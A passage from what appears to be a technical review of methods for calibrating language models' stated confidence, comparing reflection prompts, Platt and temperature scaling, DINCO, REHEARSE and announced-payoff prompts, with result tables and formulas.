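On questions with one correct answer, the second turn reduced overconfidence from 47 points to 16. It also raised AUROC from 0.584 to 0.665 on the test questions, further evidence that a second look can help with recalled facts. But as the number of correct answers grew, accuracy rose and second-turn confidence fell. On questions with six correct answers, the model was seven points underconfident in the second turn. Confidence stated with the answer barely changed, so overconfidence there shrank only because accuracy rose.

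Stated confidence should not have this problem, because the model only has to judge whether its own answer is correct, even if other answers are correct too. The model may still treat a valid alternative as a reason for doubt. If so, a prompt that asks for alternatives should also ask whether they conflict with the answer. Thinking of ibuprofen should not make the model doubt acetaminophen when the question asks for any pain reliever, but thinking of Pericles should make it doubt Cleisthenes when only one person can be the right answer.

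Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's wider knowledge, which gives it more correct answers to alternate between.

### Separating the task from the form and difficulty

Most datasets vary the task, the form of the answer and the difficulty together. Options raise accuracy through guessing, and open answers are harder to grade. If a grader rejects a share $g$ of right answers, a model with accuracy $a$ appears more overconfident by $ag$. With 80% accuracy and 10% of right answers rejected, that is eight points. Discrimination also looks worse, because about 29% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the rejections are random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as

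$$0.714 \times 0.80 + 0.286 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71.$$

A fairer test would use pairs of questions with the same answer, such as "In what year did Ada Lovelace die?" and "A woman born in December 1815 died in November at the age of 36. In what year did she die?" The answer is 1852, which the model has to recall for the first question and calculate for the second. Researchers could measure the model's accuracy in separate attempts and select recalled and derived questions with similar accuracy, so that neither group is harder for the model.

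The model would answer every question in open-ended form, and a person would check the grading. Researchers would then keep each answer fixed and ask the model to state its confidence in it, with or without a list of possible answers. The list would always include the model's own answer, since leaving it out could reveal that it was wrong. The options could not raise accuracy through guessing because the model could no longer change its answer.

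Each question would appear with a reflection prompt and with a control prompt of similar length. If a derivation gives a model more to reflect on, reflection should improve AUROC and the Brier score more on calculated years than on recalled ones, with or without the list. If calculated years showed an advantage only with the list, that advantage would depend on the form of the answer. If no advantage remained after matching for accuracy, difficulty would be the likelier explanation for the differences between existing datasets.

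## Alternatives to a reflection prompt

A reflection prompt gives a model no new information about whether its answers are right. Developers can supply that information if they have some graded questions, or they can compare the model's confidence in different answers if they can afford several calls per question. If either method produces better-calibrated confidence at the same cost, a reflection prompt is hard to justify.

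### Rescaling on graded questions

The cheapest alternative corrects the number after the model has stated it. The developer asks the model some questions with known answers, records each confidence and whether the answer was right, and fits a formula that turns stated confidence into a probability. From then on, the correction needs no extra calls. The usual formula, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, where $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$:

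$$\text{logit}(\hat c) = a\,\text{logit}(c) + b.$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat c$ the corrected one. The slope $a$ compresses or stretches the differences between confidences, and $b$ shifts all the confidences up or down. Temperature scaling has only a slope, $a = 1/T$. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested all three corrections on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Shen fitted each one on 200 multiple-choice questions and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. These are five of the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

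| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

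Temperature scaling fails on Gemma because no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model is right 25.5% of the time and always states a confidence above 50%, its ECE stays above 0.245. Platt scaling can move a confidence below 50% because it adds an intercept, $b$. Shen reports that Platt scaling improved calibration in every case, but it didn't in the last row, where the model was already well calibrated.

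Platt scaling does not change AUROC as long as $a$ is positive, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Gemma's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so its low ECE probably means that nearly every corrected confidence is close to 26%.

The right correction also depends on the dataset. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 (almost no change) on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which has questions about common misconceptions. A developer who fitted the temperature on ARC-Challenge would leave the model badly overconfident on TruthfulQA. The temperature therefore needs to be fitted on graded questions like the ones users will ask.

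Platt scaling also improves calibration without improving discrimination in newer models. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,953 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, mostly on benchmarks hard enough to produce many errors. Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.232, but AUROC stayed at 0.610. Always stating the average accuracy would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, so even the corrected confidence carried little information about individual answers.

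The answers themselves were much more informative. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to judge them, using graded answers from the same seven models. It reached an AUROC of 0.863 and a Brier score of 0.164, although its ECE of 0.107 was higher than after Platt scaling. Without labels showing which model and benchmark each answer came from, its AUROC fell to 0.813. A judge that had not been trained on graded answers was of little use, with an AUROC of only 0.532.

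Rescaling does not always work this well. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that, for confidence in individual lines of code, Platt scaling made the Brier score slightly better than that of a constant guess but left ECE high. The choice of method also matters. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling did best overall of four methods, while isotonic regression was unstable when there were few graded examples.

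Developers can also use graded answers to correct a model's confidence before the model states it. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then adjusted the model's activations until the stated confidence came close to the target. On MATH, this steering lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each final confidence was an average of 50 samples. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead report the probe's estimate directly.

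### Reflection as an input to rescaling

Ordinary rescaling treats all answers with the same stated confidence alike, but an additional input can separate them. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, added one for conversations in which a user may suggest an answer. In its simplest form, $u$ is 1 if the user made a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and $z$ is the model's original confidence signal:

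$$\text{logit}(\hat c) = \alpha z + \beta + \gamma_1 u + \gamma_2 z u.$$

The developer fits all four parameters on graded examples. An extra input helps only to the extent that it predicts errors, so on question answering, with token probability as the signal, the longer formula's benefit depended on how often users' suggestions were right. When every suggestion was right, the longer formula explained 13.1% of the variation in correctness, compared with 2.0% for ordinary Platt scaling. When a quarter were right, the figures were 4.9% and 4.7%.

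The model's own reflection can serve as that input. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, treat reflection as a shift away from the model's first predictions and rescale confidence by comparing the two. They report that this can improve calibration on difficult reasoning questions. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not taken from their paper, shows why the comparison can be useful. Let $z_1$ be the log-odds of the first confidence and $z_2$ the log-odds after reflection:

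$$\text{logit}(\hat c) = \alpha z_1 + \gamma\,(z_2 - z_1) + \beta.$$

Suppose the graded questions give $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -0.5$. The model first states 90% for two answers. After reflection, it keeps one at 90% and lowers the other to 70%. The formula gives 65% for the first answer and 32% for the second. The second is so low because, on the graded questions, answers whose confidence dropped were wrong more often than the lowered confidence implied.

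If reflection lowers the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, it does not improve the formula's results, because $\beta$ can already make that adjustment.

### Rating the alternatives separately

DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence) uses no graded answers. It assumes that a model that has little information about a subject will accept almost any claim about it. For example, a model that lacks someone's birth year may give 60% confidence to 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use this inconsistency to correct the model's confidence.

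The model first answers the question and produces several alternative answers. It then rates each answer in a separate call, so that no rating can influence another. DINCO divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

$$\hat c_0 = \frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_j$ the confidence in alternative $j$. If the model assigns 90% to its main answer and 60% and 30% to two incompatible alternatives, the total is 180% and the corrected confidence is 90/180, or 50%.

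The weight $w_j$ prevents double counting. A small language model checks whether each alternative contradicts the main answer and whether it repeats another alternative. If the 30% alternative only reworded the main answer, its weight would be close to 0, and the corrected confidence would be 90/150, or 60%. This check should also help with questions that have several correct answers, since naming ibuprofen as a headache drug does not contradict naming acetaminophen.

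DINCO then averages this result with the agreement among repeated samples. In the first example, if seven of ten sampled answers match the main one, the final confidence is the average of 50% and 70%, or 60%. The two parts capture different things, since the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write matched the answer it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

On average, DINCO's ECE was lower than that of the best competing method by 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in written biographies, so its gain over plain confidence was at least as large. DINCO also did better with ten calls to the model than agreement alone with 100 samples. However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin count P(True) as a form of verbalized confidence and used it in their analysis of Qwen3-8B, so the results don't only concern percentages that a model writes.

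The formula has two limits that matter when choosing a dataset. Its denominator is never less than 1, so it can lower confidence but never raise it, and it cannot correct underconfidence on easy questions. When the total exceeds 1, dividing by it leaves no probability for the case in which every candidate is wrong. If a question has a false premise, all the candidates may accept it, and DINCO would then divide the confidence among them even though they are all wrong.

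### A record of past confidence

*REHEARSE* puts graded examples into the prompt instead of into a formula, and does not change the model's weights. The model first plays a 50-round game, answering a four-option question from TruthfulQA and stating its confidence in each round. Scoring is logarithmic. At 90% confidence, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the figures are 60 and 187. A summary then lists every round, with running totals and a verdict such as "overconfident". The model reads this summary before each new question and is told to think step by step.

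Fang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on four models with questions from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The comparison includes two kinds of reflection, so it is a rare test of these methods on the same questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Judging its own answer | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.668 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.683 |
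| Record of the game only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Record and reasoning (full method) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reasoning. Reasoning alone lowered ECE by 0.145, but it also raised accuracy by 14.3 points, so better answers could explain nearly all of the drop in ECE. The record lowered ECE by a further 0.036 but also slightly lowered AUROC. Judging the finished answer improved calibration more than the record alone did, and it didn't change accuracy.

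Much of the average improvement also comes from a weak baseline. With the plain prompt, Gemma 3 27B solved only 29.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and 94.8% with the full method. For the two reasoning models, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, the full method lowered ECE by only 0.014 and 0.020, and AUROC fell for both.

*REHEARSE* attributes the effect of the game to its scoring rule, under which honest confidence earns the most points. A comparison in the same paper casts doubt on this. The researchers also tried a rule that adds $c - \tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper as well, but if the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

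$$(2q - 1)\left(c - \tfrac14\right),$$

so a player should state the highest confidence allowed whenever $q$ is above 50% and the lowest whenever it is below. Yet ECE was only 0.011 higher on average than with the logarithmic rule. The models were probably responding to the record of their mistakes, or to the verdict "overconfident", and not working out how to score well. A neutral text of the same length would have been a useful control, but none of the three ablations includes one.

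The game needs the right answers to its 50 questions, although the paper describes the method as needing no labelled calibration data. The questions do not have to come from the dataset the developer cares about, which is an advantage over rescaling, and ten rounds often worked about as well as 50. Each use of the method requires a longer prompt and the reasoning.

### Announced payoffs

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) states a scoring rule in the prompt without grading the model's answers. The rule gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks for a confidence and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when $p$ is above 70%.

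When a model declined to answer a PopQA question, the researchers asked for its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so they could tell whether it had been right to decline. The comparison below is between declining and ordinary stated confidence, with the confidence threshold set to withhold the same share of answers. Selectivity is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld.

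| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, I-CALM | Selectivity, stated confidence | Selectivity, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.389 | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.533 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.490 |

ECE fell for all three models, but GPT-5 mini became slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold. The paper's headline 28.7% gain in selectivity is the average of the three models' relative changes, and most of it comes from the old Llama model. GPT-5 mini answered only 56.4% of the questions at first.

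The payoffs seem to matter most for calibration. Removing them raised GPT-5 mini's ECE from 0.10 to 0.17, about the same as for ordinary stated confidence, while removing the principles raised it only to 0.12. Part of the gain may come from the procedure, because payoffs make the model decline more often, and stating its confidence right after writing "I don't know" probably lowers the number. On a dataset where about half of the answers are wrong, lower confidence improves ECE.

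GPT-5 mini did not calculate what the payoffs implied. When Zong, Li and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of its right answers that the model gave barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%. When declining was worth 40 points, it always scored higher than answering, yet the model still gave 67.7% of its right answers. A developer can use payoffs to make a model more cautious, but cannot use them to set a particular error rate.

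### Which gains need graded answers

Graded answers are the most reliable way to correct a model's overall confidence, because they show how accurate it is on a given kind of question. They also seem to work better in a formula than in a prompt. Platt scaling removed nearly nine-tenths of the ECE in the answers that Hayes and colleagues collected, while the record of the game alone removed about a tenth in *REHEARSE*. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and questions, and the game's questions came from another dataset. But a model given a list of its past mistakes has to infer the correction that a formula applies exactly.

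Prompting alone can produce better answers, more caution and sometimes better discrimination. Step-by-step reasoning, announced payoffs and DINCO all produce gains of this kind, although DINCO needs about ten calls per question. None of these methods can measure how often the model is right on a new dataset. The outside judge and training on a teacher's critiques improved discrimination by using graded answers, but both required training a model, not just fitting two parameters.

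A developer who can grade 200 answers should therefore rescale first, then test whether reflection adds anything. To do this, the developer can fit Platt scaling separately to the confidence stated before and after reflection, then compare Brier score and AUROC on questions not used for fitting, keeping the answers the same. If reflection had only lowered confidence overall, the two rescaled versions would score about the same, and the extra call would be unnecessary. A developer without graded answers has more reason to try reflection, but cannot tell whether it has lowered confidence too little or too much.
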